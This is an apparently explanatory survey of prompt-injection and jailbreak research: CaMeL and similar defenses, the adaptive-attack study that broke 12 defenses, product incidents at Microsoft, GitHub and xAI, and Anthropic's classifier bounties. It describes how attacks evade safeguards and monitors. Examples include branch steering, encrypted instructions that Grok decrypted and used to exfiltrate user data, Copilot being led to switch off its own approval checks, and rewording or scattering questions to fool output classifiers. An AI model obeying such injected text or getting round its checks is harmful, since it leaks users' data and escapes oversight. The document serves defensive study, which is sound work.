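The labels have to follow the data through every calculation. In a simplified version with two marks, U for untrusted and S for secret, a value computed from x and y carries the marks of both:

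label(result) = label(x) ∪ label(y)

A message that combines a stranger's text, which is untrusted, with a bank balance, which is secret, is both untrusted and secret, and a policy can stop it from being sent.

CaMeL provides much of the protection that parameterized queries gave databases. The plan is like a command with blanks, and the contents of the email can only fill the blanks. The interpreter keeps the two separate, so it doesn't matter that the model can't. Rewording the injection doesn't help the attacker, because the defense doesn't have to recognise it. In *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, the well-known security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) thought this looked like "an important advance".

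### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Most tests of CaMeL use *AgentDojo* (2024), a simulated set of email, banking, travel and messaging tools with 97 tasks and 629 security tests. In the revised CaMeL paper, an agent completed 77% of the tasks with the defense and 84% without it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as eliminating nearly all attacks in these tests while keeping task performance comparable.

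Later tests found that CaMeL reduced task completion more than earlier results had shown. Of the ten defenses that Ma and colleagues compared, CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that switching on the policy checks halved the number of tasks completed.

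Planning in advance can reduce how many tasks an agent completes, even without policy checks. An ordinary agent looks at what a tool returns and then decides what to do next. CaMeL's privileged model has to write code to handle the result before anyone has seen it, so developers must describe the format of every tool's output. Peters-Gill and colleagues wrote these descriptions and left the policies off. CaMeL still reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents share. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so it may shrink as models get better at writing programs. Better programming won't by itself remove the loss caused by policy checks.

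One recent result favors training. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a defense based on CaMeL's principle in agents that run commands on a computer. The defense allowed only commands derived from the user's request. It did not clearly reduce successful attacks, while models with SecAlign training did measurably better than the same models without it. But the test used only a gate on commands, without CaMeL's interpreter or quarantined model, and the paper did not extend its conclusion to the full system. The result is weak evidence against CaMeL, but it gives developers reason to doubt that copying only one part would be enough.

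### What a fixed plan does not cover

For some requests, the plan depends on untrusted data. If a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the privileged model can't write the steps without reading the list. Ma and colleagues found that such requests were also the easiest to attack. With no defense, a standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time on these requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two more specific kinds of request.

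CaMeL also does not guarantee that the quarantined model's answers are true. For example, text planted in an email can still make a summary of it false. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and people who have to approve too many actions start approving everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, said he had trouble with such policies himself.

The labels have gaps as well. CaMeL blocks a step such as "if the balance is high, email this stranger", because the email would reveal something about the balance. Garby and colleagues showed that a program can hide the connection. Suppose two values, a and b, start out true and public:

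- If the balance is high, the program sets a to false.
- If a is still true, it sets b to false.
- If b is still true, it emails the stranger.

When the balance is high, a becomes false and secret, and the program skips the second step. CaMeL changes a label only when a step runs, so b stays true and public, and the email goes out. When the balance is low, b becomes false and no email goes out. The stranger can tell whether the balance is high by whether the email arrives. An injected instruction can't make the privileged model write such a program, because that model never receives the instruction. This makes the problem more a flaw in CaMeL's guarantee than an attack someone could readily use.

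Garby and colleagues responded with a small programming language for agents. A computer-checked proof guarantees, roughly, that changing a secret can't change what outsiders see, as long as the program finishes and nobody has deliberately relaxed a label. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

### Screens, and agents that give each other orders

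Planning in advance is harder for an agent that works by looking at a screen and clicking, because the plan has to allow for login pages, cookie notices and failed clicks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to this kind of agent. The plans averaged about 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 and 4 on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

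An attacker could no longer add steps to the plan but could still influence which branch the agent took, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, an advertisement can imitate a cookie notice, so that a harmless step for closing such notices takes the agent to the attacker's website. They also used gradients to alter an advertisement's pixels so that it fooled the model that reads the screen. Someone who supplies an advertisement can control every pixel in it, so this attack avoids critics' earlier objection to adversarial examples, that someone in front of a camera can't.

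Peters-Gill and colleagues found another weakness in systems where agents give each other instructions. They asked a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. One agent fetched the applications from a database that contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent put the summary, including that instruction, into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

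Their repair sends the request and the untrusted data separately, and the receiving agent plans without seeing the data. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the repair. On AssetOpsBench, the repair lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points.

Other recent designs are less strict. *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) lets the agent work normally but compares its actions with a list that a separate planner makes from the user's request alone. On one benchmark, this lowered the attack success rate from 72.8% to 0%, with a false alarm rate of 1.49%. That benchmark uses prepared inputs instead of complete tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how much work the agent would still get done.

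### What developers promise

AI companies have not claimed to have fully solved prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that OpenAI had launched its Atlas browser with little detail about how it handled the problem. Stuckey, the company's head of information security, then posted a longer explanation that acknowledged the problem was unsolved. In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that no browser agent was immune, and that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk. A month later OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

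Some current advice therefore focuses on limiting which abilities an agent combines. Willison warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders in one agent. Meta's "Rule of Two" allows at most two of these in a session unless a person approves the agent's actions. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), the security researcher Ariel Fogel calls such rules helpful but incomplete, because some attacks need only two of the three. He adds that lists of permitted commands have sometimes made an attack easier, because the agent already had permission to run what the attacker needed.

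### Flaws in products, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. An attacker only had to send an employee an email, and its wording got past Microsoft's injection detector. When the employee later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email and leak internal data through a web address that loaded automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, and the researchers published it in June.

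The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, on 29 June 2025. Planted text could make Copilot edit its own settings so that it no longer needed the user's approval to run commands. Microsoft released a fix in August. The flaw was in the system's design as well as the model, because an agent should not be able to switch off its own restrictions.

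A flaw in xAI's chatbot Grok remained open for longer. The security company Adversa AI put encrypted instructions on a web page, along with the key and directions for decrypting them. According to Xakep's *Исследователи обошли защиту Grok и Gemini, отправляя ИИ зашифрованные промпты* (2026), filters received only meaningless characters. When a user asked for a summary of the page, Grok decrypted the instructions with its own programming tool, and no filter checked the result. Grok then sent the conversation and the user's name, approximate location and subscription level to the attacker's server. The attack worked in about 40% of 20 attempts, and most failures came from decryption mistakes.

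Adversa AI reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026 and wrote again on 4 and 10 August. xAI had accepted the report but gave no date for a fix. The researchers published on 20 August, 78 days after their first report, and Xakep reported that the flaw was still unpatched at the end of the month. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes the attack as leaking "full Grok chat histories". This is somewhat overstated, because the researchers had tested it only on the current conversation.

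Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported that, that same week, other researchers had made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a password from a user's inbox. Punto Informatico's *Grok svela dati personali con la generazione dei riassunti* reported that Microsoft did patch that flaw.

RBC-Ukraine's *Grok может слить хакерам ваши чаты* reports that the researchers also tried encrypted instructions on Google's Gemini but could not steal data this way, because Gemini's programming tool had no direct access to outside websites. The restriction prevented the theft even though the instructions had worked on the model. It did not stop Gemini from writing a forbidden guide to making an incendiary weapon, because that required no outside connection.

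## What counts as a broken safeguard in a language model

Researchers who test defenses for language models disagree about what shows that a defense has failed. Some consider a defense broken as soon as an attack designed for it succeeds. Others ask how much time, money and skill the attack took. The disagreement covers both defenses against prompt injection and safeguards, the measures developers use to stop people from misusing a model.

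In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) took the stricter view that nobody should call a defense robust if any adaptive attack beats it. The 14 authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and smaller organisations, and some had earlier extracted training data from ChatGPT. They attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection and got past all of them, although the original papers for most had reported attack success rates near zero.

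They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because their aim was "not to study how hard it is to break any particular defense". They accepted that some systems are secure because breaking them would take more computation than anybody has, as with a good cipher. But they did not count a defense as secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day.

### One loop, four kinds of attacker

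All the attacks repeat the same four steps:

1. Propose one or more texts that might work.
2. Send them to the defended model and score the results.
3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Use them to update the way the attacker writes the next batch.

Gradient attacks, which had worked well on images, are the least reliable of the four kinds. Unlike a pixel, a word can't be altered by a tiny amount. The attack has to calculate how to change the numbers that represent each token, then substitute a real token with similar numbers, which may have a quite different effect. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to find a suffix of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues used it on only one defense.

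In the reinforcement learning attack, a second language model attacks the target. It writes a text, receives the target's reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. After 32 such sessions on the same task, a training algorithm adjusts the attacking model's weights to make it write more texts like the high-scoring ones. The attacking model also receives the methods section of the paper describing the defense.

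The search attack keeps a pool of earlier attempts and doesn't change the attacking model's weights. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads some of these attempts, along with the target's responses, and writes eight new versions. Another model rates each result from 1 to 10, because a yes-or-no score would not distinguish near misses from other failures. The search could send up to 800 queries per task.

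The fourth kind of attacker is a person, who goes through the same steps by hand.

Automated attackers can also raise their scores without breaking the safeguard. StruQ trains a model to ignore instructions in the data it reads. The reinforcement learning attacker raised its score against StruQ by repeating a phrase many times, but only because language models tend to repeat what they have just read. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

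### How the 12 defenses did

| Type | Defense | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | over 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO (adds text tuned against known jailbreaks) | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign (a later version of SecAlign) | 96% |
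| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | 90% or more |
| Filtering | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defense |

These figures do not show which defenses are stronger, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defense on its own benchmark and chose whichever attack they thought would work best.

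Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could finish the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help, because the injected step still appears to be necessary for carrying out that request. These injections can also look like ordinary office notices, so a filter that blocked them would block many real notices.

Fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, while the search succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compared this to the image defenses, where only training that kept generating new attacks had given real protection.

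The last two defenses in the table rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarize the material. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the material. The search succeeded 76% of the time without details of this method. With them, it generated injections that made the agent act differently when it was only summarizing, and the success rate rose to 95%. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. The attack got around this by redefining the user's task instead of openly replacing it.

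The results also depended heavily on which language model the defense protected. The next table gives the success rates of a standard fixed attack and then the search attack on 80 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30%, 100% | 0%, 75% | 35%, 100% | 5%, 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28%, 99% | 0%, 47% | 28%, 99% | 1%, 99% |
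| PIGuard | 0%, 71% | 0%, 49% | 1%, 61% | 0%, 64% |
| MELON | 0%, 89% | 0%, 71% | 23%, 95% | 0%, 84% |

The paper's most striking contrast, from 1% to over 95% for Spotlighting, comes from a model that already had MetaSecAlign's training. On Gemini, Spotlighting hardly helped even against the fixed attack. This is a worse result for Spotlighting, but it also means the fixed test was less misleading than that contrast suggests.

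Nasr and colleagues concluded that defenses based on prompting offered no improvement over an undefended model. This is true of three of the four models, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. They believed a larger budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini as well, but they did not test this. PIGuard reduced successful attacks on all four models, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks the Gemini agent completed from 74% to 39%.

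### The human contest

More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, including $8,000 for first place. The contest had 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. In each, an entrant wrote a text that an AI agent would come across while working, then watched what the agent did. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens in the text, so shorter attacks scored higher. The organisers did not tell entrants which defenses they might face.

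At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 tasks that both people and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded on 69%. The comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each task and the program had a single run. Only three entrants attempted all 29 tasks. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse. The contest is strong evidence that a crowd finds attacks a program misses, but it doesn't show that one skilled person usually beats the program.

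The contest also recorded the share of all submissions that succeeded, but these rates are too unreliable to measure how much harder a defense makes an attack. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was 11.1% without MELON and 0.4% with it, so MELON seems to have made attacks much harder. But on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was higher with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). PromptGuard only blocks suspicious text, so it is unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack. More probably, different people attempted the two challenges, or the same people had improved by the second.

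### How image research set a misleading example

Nasr and colleagues blamed the weak tests partly on the field's history. In most of computer security, people find the best attacks, using programs as tools. Research on images was an exception, because an algorithm that needs little compute, such as projected gradient descent, could beat most defenses better than any person could. Researchers got used to running a standard algorithm and reporting the result.

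When researchers moved on to language models, they looked for attack algorithms like those used on image models. The ones they found were slow and expensive, needed a lot of tuning, and regularly did worse than skilled people. Many researchers then tested their defenses on old collections of jailbreaks, or briefly ran a general-purpose attack without adapting it. Nasr and colleagues thought testing had become worse than it was in the early work on images.

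Nasr and colleagues advised inventors of defenses to spend some time trying to break them by hand and to make it easy for others to do the same. USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference, later accepted the paper, so it reached both fields.

### What the study left out, and how others responded

The study did not test CaMeL or similar systems, because most of the attacks in the benchmark could not have succeeded against them. The results therefore provide little evidence about defenses built into the software around a model.

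The attackers also had an advantage against filters, because their search program saw the filter's confidence score each time, which a company would not normally reveal. This is reasonable under Kerckhoffs's principle, since an attacker might get a copy of the filter. But an outsider without the scores might need a very different number of queries than the program did. Nasr and colleagues accepted that filters can still stop careless attackers.

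Some inventors of defenses had promised less than the study's summary might suggest. *SecAlign* (2024) claimed strong protection even against attacks not used in its training, but also said that it was not a complete solution on its own. A revised version of *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports that the training lowered the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on a newer Qwen model from 26.7% to 2.2%, and also includes a test with GCG. The AgentDojo result shows that the training works on other models, but tests with fixed attacks do not answer the main criticism.

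Researchers have largely accepted the criticism in newer work. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes training a separate attacking model against each version of the model under test. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that every type of defense in its comparison did worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. Even *SecOPD* (2026), which proposes a defense against adaptive attacks, cautions against treating any defense as complete protection.

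One recent test supports putting the defense outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on nine defenses meant to keep a model from revealing secrets, tested with more than 20,000 attacks from a program that learned from its failures. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code checked each reply before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter probably works best when the developer knows exactly what to block. It is much harder to write one that recognises every dangerous piece of chemistry advice.

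Models themselves may also have become harder to fool. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reused the 80 AgentDojo tasks. Its adaptive attack succeeded on 6 of them within 25 queries, and an existing attack succeeded on 2. In the 2025 study, the search had succeeded on all 80 against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, usually within about 13 queries. The comparison is rough because the attacks and models differ. The 2026 paper concludes that prompt injection "is not solved", which is correct by the stricter standard. Someone interested in how much effort an attack takes would also want to know how much harder it had become.

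### Why Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks

Anthropic used something closer to the cost standard for its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes safeguards meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of harmful questions in a subject, rather than to prevent every harmful answer.

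They reasoned that making such a weapon takes many steps, and that someone without training needs detailed and reliable help with most of them. Getting one answer out of a model by luck would not be enough. They illustrated this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the attacker needs a detailed answer at every step, the chance of getting through N steps is

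0.6 × 0.6 × … (N times) = 0.6ᴺ

For ten steps, this is about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker would get nearly all the answers at once.

The argument is sensible, but the number is not a real estimate of risk. It treats the steps as independent and assumes the attacker can't try again or look anything up elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues offered the model only as an illustration. A person with some training might need help with only one difficult step, so a jailbreak that works on a single question could be enough.

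### How the classifiers work

The safeguard consists of two classifiers placed around the main model. The input classifier reads the user's message. The output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it and estimates after each token whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the reply stops.

The "constitution" is a list, written in ordinary language, of permitted and forbidden subjects. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers on both kinds of subject. Other programs then translate and reword them or add known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the list and generate new examples.

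The permitted subjects matter because a classifier trained only on harmful examples would tend to block anything that mentions chemistry.

### The private bounty and the public challenge

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. Of 800 applicants, 405 were invited and about 183 actively took part. They had to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it worked on. Anthropic described the system's design to them, so the test was adaptive in the sense that Nasr and colleagues demanded.

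A language model graded the answers against a list of facts that an unprotected model would normally give. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the unprotected model's. For most of the program, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed, which is more help than a real attacker would normally get.

Nobody passed all ten questions. Of 113 reports, nine passed more than six questions. When the graders required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report passed more than five. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total. It estimated from usage logs that participants had spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. That interval depends partly on participants' self-reported hours.

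The most successful entrants mainly exploited the grading. Some reworded questions until they sounded harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to mention many of the listed facts. Sharma and colleagues thought many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggested.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had detected the harmful text, but a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens before the reply stopped. This illustrates Evtimov's point that the weakness in a machine learning system is often in the code between its parts.

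In February 2025 Anthropic opened a newer version to the public for a week and challenged participants to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants sent more than 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them succeeded on all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total.

By the stricter standard, this meant the classifiers were broken. The challenge is harder to interpret by the standard of attacker effort. The 3,700 hours are the total for all participants, including the many who failed, and a skilled attacker might need far less time. But the attack took a large crowd several days, while the jailbreaks that circulated online for unprotected models took no work to use.

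### What the safeguard costs ordinary users

The prototype that withstood the private bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, far too much for a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, aimed only at chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Users with chemistry questions noticed a larger increase in refusals.

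In automated tests, this version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. These attacks came from a prepared collection, though some were of kinds the classifiers had never seen. So the evidence for strong protection and the evidence for few refusals came from different systems. The public challenge mattered partly because it tested a more usable version against human attackers.

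### The 2026 version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in the original design. An attacker could scatter pieces of a question through a harmless document and have the model put them together. An attacker could also have the model replace suspicious words in its reply with innocent ones. Because the output classifier checked only the reply, it could not detect what the reply was about.

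Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. A jailbreak that makes the answers worse is less useful to someone who can't check them. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that a better one might reduce accuracy only slightly.

The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the question. It worked better but cost half as much again as the old pair, so Anthropic added a cheap first check. While the main model writes, it produces large sets of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up, at almost no extra cost because the model has already computed them. If the result looks suspicious, the system calls the full classifier and combines the two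 scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. An attacker now has to fool the classifier, which reads the text, and also avoid causing suspicious activity inside the model.

Anthropic tested four designs with bounties of up to $25,000 or $35,000. It counted an attack as serious if the attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the normal detail.

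| Design | Computing cost (original = 100) | Serious attacks found | Queries by testers | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and convincing. The improvement in refusals is smaller than it looks in the paper's summary, where Cunningham and colleagues compare 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. In their own tests, the original design refused only 0.073%, and two of the other designs refused less than the final one.

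The evidence that the final design is the most secure is also weak. Testers found one serious attack on it in 198,000 queries. At the original pair's rate of 13 in 695,000, they would have found about 3.7. If attacks turn up independently, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none at that rate. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design, needed 30 hours to find the one serious attack, and found no universal jailbreak.

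That last result can prove little. Bounty participants also found no universal jailbreak for the two-classifier design, but according to a footnote, experts outside the program found several, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Timing the experts

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, contains the clearest measurements of how much effort an attack takes. The institute is a government body that tests leading models, often before release. Its experts looked for universal jailbreaks that would extract answers about biological misuse from two models released six months apart. The earlier model took them 10 minutes, using a method that was already public. The later model took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new method.

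The institute had also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. By the stricter standard, all the systems were equally broken and there had been no progress. But the time measurements show a difference that could matter a great deal to a developer or a government.

The improvement was uneven. Simple jailbreaks still worked on some recent models, and a model with strong protection against questions about biology could be much weaker on other subjects. More capable models were not generally safer. Across the models in a public contest, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute thought that the amount of work the developer had put into the safeguards mattered most.

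A figure of seven hours reflects only one team's search on one model, and a better team or a new tool might need much less time. Like robust accuracy, the figure can only fall as attacks improve. It also covers only the first successful attack. Once someone publishes the method, the next person may need only a few minutes, as happened with the first of the two models. Expert time is therefore most informative when the developer can detect new jailbreaks and block them quickly, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do.

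The institute argued that safeguards can still be worthwhile if they only delay misuse, because this gives governments and companies time to prepare.

### One filter and two attackers

Suppose a filter stops 95% of harmful attempts, and each attempt has the same independent 5% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

An attacker with unlimited tries will need 20 on average. The chance of having succeeded passes 50% at the 14th try and 95% at the 59th. A program could send that many messages in a few minutes, so by either standard the filter gives very little protection against this attacker.

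Now suppose the company closes an account after five blocked attempts. The attacker's chance of getting anything through before that happens is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Nasr and colleagues would still call the filter broken, because the attacker can open more accounts and would need only 12 to have a 95% chance. Someone who judges a filter by how much time and money it takes to beat would ask how hard it is to open 12 accounts. The ban hardly matters if each account needs only a new email address, but it may stop almost everyone if each needs a verified identity.

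Whether a safeguard counts as broken also depends on what the attacker needs. If an attacker needs ten separate answers and each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of getting all ten before five attempts are blocked is less than one in a billion. But if the first success reveals a universal jailbreak, the other nine answers follow easily, and the chance rises to about 23%. This is a good reason to concentrate on universal jailbreaks when an attacker needs many answers. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that can lose a whole mailbox to a single injection.

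Real attempts are not independent, because a skilled attacker learns from each refusal. The tenth try may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Jain, Hartmann and Li tested agents across 21 scenarios in *Adaptive Adversaries* and found that attacks succeeded only 0% to 1% of the time when counting just the attacker's first turn. A developer who measured only first attempts would greatly underestimate an attacker who could keep trying.

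The ban also works only if attackers have to practise where the company can see them. Someone trying to get past Anthropic's classifiers has to send the attempts to Anthropic, which can watch for them and close the account. But an attacker who plants instructions in emails can practise on their own copy of the assistant, so a limit of five tries hardly affects them. The stricter standard is therefore the better guide for prompt injection.

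## Whether the security mindset suits AI alignment

Closing an attacker's accounts helps only if there is an attacker. Alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intended, also worry about models that cause harm without anyone trying to make them do so. Some think computer security is the best guide to alignment, while others think it misleads them.

In 2024 Nicholas Carlini gave alignment researchers a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (Carlini, 2024). He said he was probably among those there who knew least about alignment, and presented his own field as a warning.

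### Carlini's warning

Making a model look aligned is easy. GPT-4 refused when asked how to end all humans, but Carlini said there were endless ways to reword such a question and get an answer. Alignment researchers want a model that behaves well in the worst case, and researchers in his field, adversarial machine learning, had wanted the same of image classifiers. By his count, they had written over 9,000 papers in ten years, with very limited progress on a task any five-year-old can do, such as telling a cat from guacamole.

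He found this alarming because the problem was so easy to check. The goal was clear, since the right answer was the image's original label, and anyone who could train a model could also attack it with gradients. Ordinary software offers no such method, so people have to hunt for bugs one at a time. Yet researchers kept publishing defenses that did not work. He showed a recording of one of them, Sabre, failing after he changed one character of the attack code.

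Some people had told Carlini to judge the field by its best work, so he also showed how the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had changed over time. In 2020 the trend seemed to point to about 90% by 2024, but progress levelled off. "Very limited" is a little harsh, given how far the best figure had risen since 2018, but the best classifier still got about a quarter of the images wrong under attack. Carlini acknowledged that the field might have made the problem too hard by letting the attacker see the whole model and change any pixel.

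He expected alignment researchers to have a worse time, because they cannot define success so neatly. Nobody knows how to write a function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. An attack algorithm would also need something smoother than 1 or 0, so that it could tell when it was getting closer. Attackers therefore use a substitute. They look for a string of text s that, when they add it to the question, raises

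log p("Sure, here is how to build a bomb" | question + s)

This often works, because a model that has begun to agree usually continues. But a model might give the instructions after a different opening, so a low value does not show that the model is safe. Gradients also help much less with text than with pixels. Carlini feared that researchers would claim robustness without defining it, and that the only way to check would be to have people try their best for a while.

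This prediction held for the 12 defenses that he and others broke in 2025, but those were defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, the part of the subject closest to his own field.

Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research group FAR.AI, asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini agreed that it might, because there are far fewer possible inputs. A text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms, while an image of a million values, each with 256 levels, can take about 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Both numbers are much too large for anyone to check every input. But he worried about testing, because he could tell within two days whether an image defense worked and didn't think anybody could do that for a language model.

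### Choosing an easier problem

Carlini advised his audience to avoid any problem that contains the adversarial example problem, "because if it is, you're going to lose". Building a model that never gives a harmful answer contains that older problem, because the model would have to resist every adversarial input.

Carlini said there were many ways to choose better problems but did not describe any. His later work includes some examples. CaMeL, which he helped design, limits what can happen after an attacker fools the model. In a Harvard lecture, according to a write-up by a student, Cakar, he was most optimistic about guarantees such as differential privacy, which hold even if nobody understands what the model has learned. He conceded that training this way was not yet normal practice.

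These examples protect data and tools. It is harder to see how to apply the advice to a model's aims, but one option is to limit the damage any single action can do. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and good average behavior is enough, from high-stakes ones, where a developer has to avoid the worst case. The problem is easier for a company that can undo a model's mistakes.

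"Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability" proposes adversarial training for high-stakes settings and tests it on a classifier meant to reject story continuations in which somebody gets hurt. Contractors with a search tool took 13 minutes to find a mistake before the training and 26 minutes after it. This is useful progress if the aim is to slow an attacker down, but it is a long way from a model that never fails.

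### What an attacker's failure proves

Carlini argued that the security mindset is relevant even to alignment researchers who are not worried about attackers, because an attacker gives a good estimate of the true worst case. If someone who is trying to make a model misbehave can't do it, he said, "randomness alone is also not going to make it work". He applied this argument to a model that discovers by itself how to deceive its user.

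If an attacker can submit every input the model will later receive and is skilled enough to find any that cause trouble, then finding none shows that none will come up by chance.

A weak attack shows much less. Suppose testers send a model 10,000 prompts, and their method is no better than choosing prompts at random. A model that fails on 3 prompts in 10,000 would still have about a 5% chance of passing. If a million people then each sent it one prompt a day, it would fail about 300 times a day. Many attacks in Carlini's career failed because someone had carried them out badly, so his premise depends on testing language models properly, which he said nobody could yet do.

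Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, had described a similar limit in February 2018. He thought the difficulty of guaranteeing good behavior in the worst case was one of the most likely reasons that existing methods might never produce an aligned system. He imagined a search that takes 2ᴺ seconds to find a model's Nth failure. A day of searching would find 16 failures and a year would find 24. If 1,000 copies of the model then worked for a year and met failures at the same rate as the search, they would encounter 34 failures, including ten that a year of searching had missed, even if nobody attacked them.

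The world can also produce inputs that an attacker can't. Suppose a model behaves badly only when it reads the prime factors of a number too large for anyone to factor today. No tester can write that prompt, but somebody may publish the factors in 20 years. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which builds on Christiano's work, describes the general worry that a model will perform well in training but behave unacceptably on some input in use.

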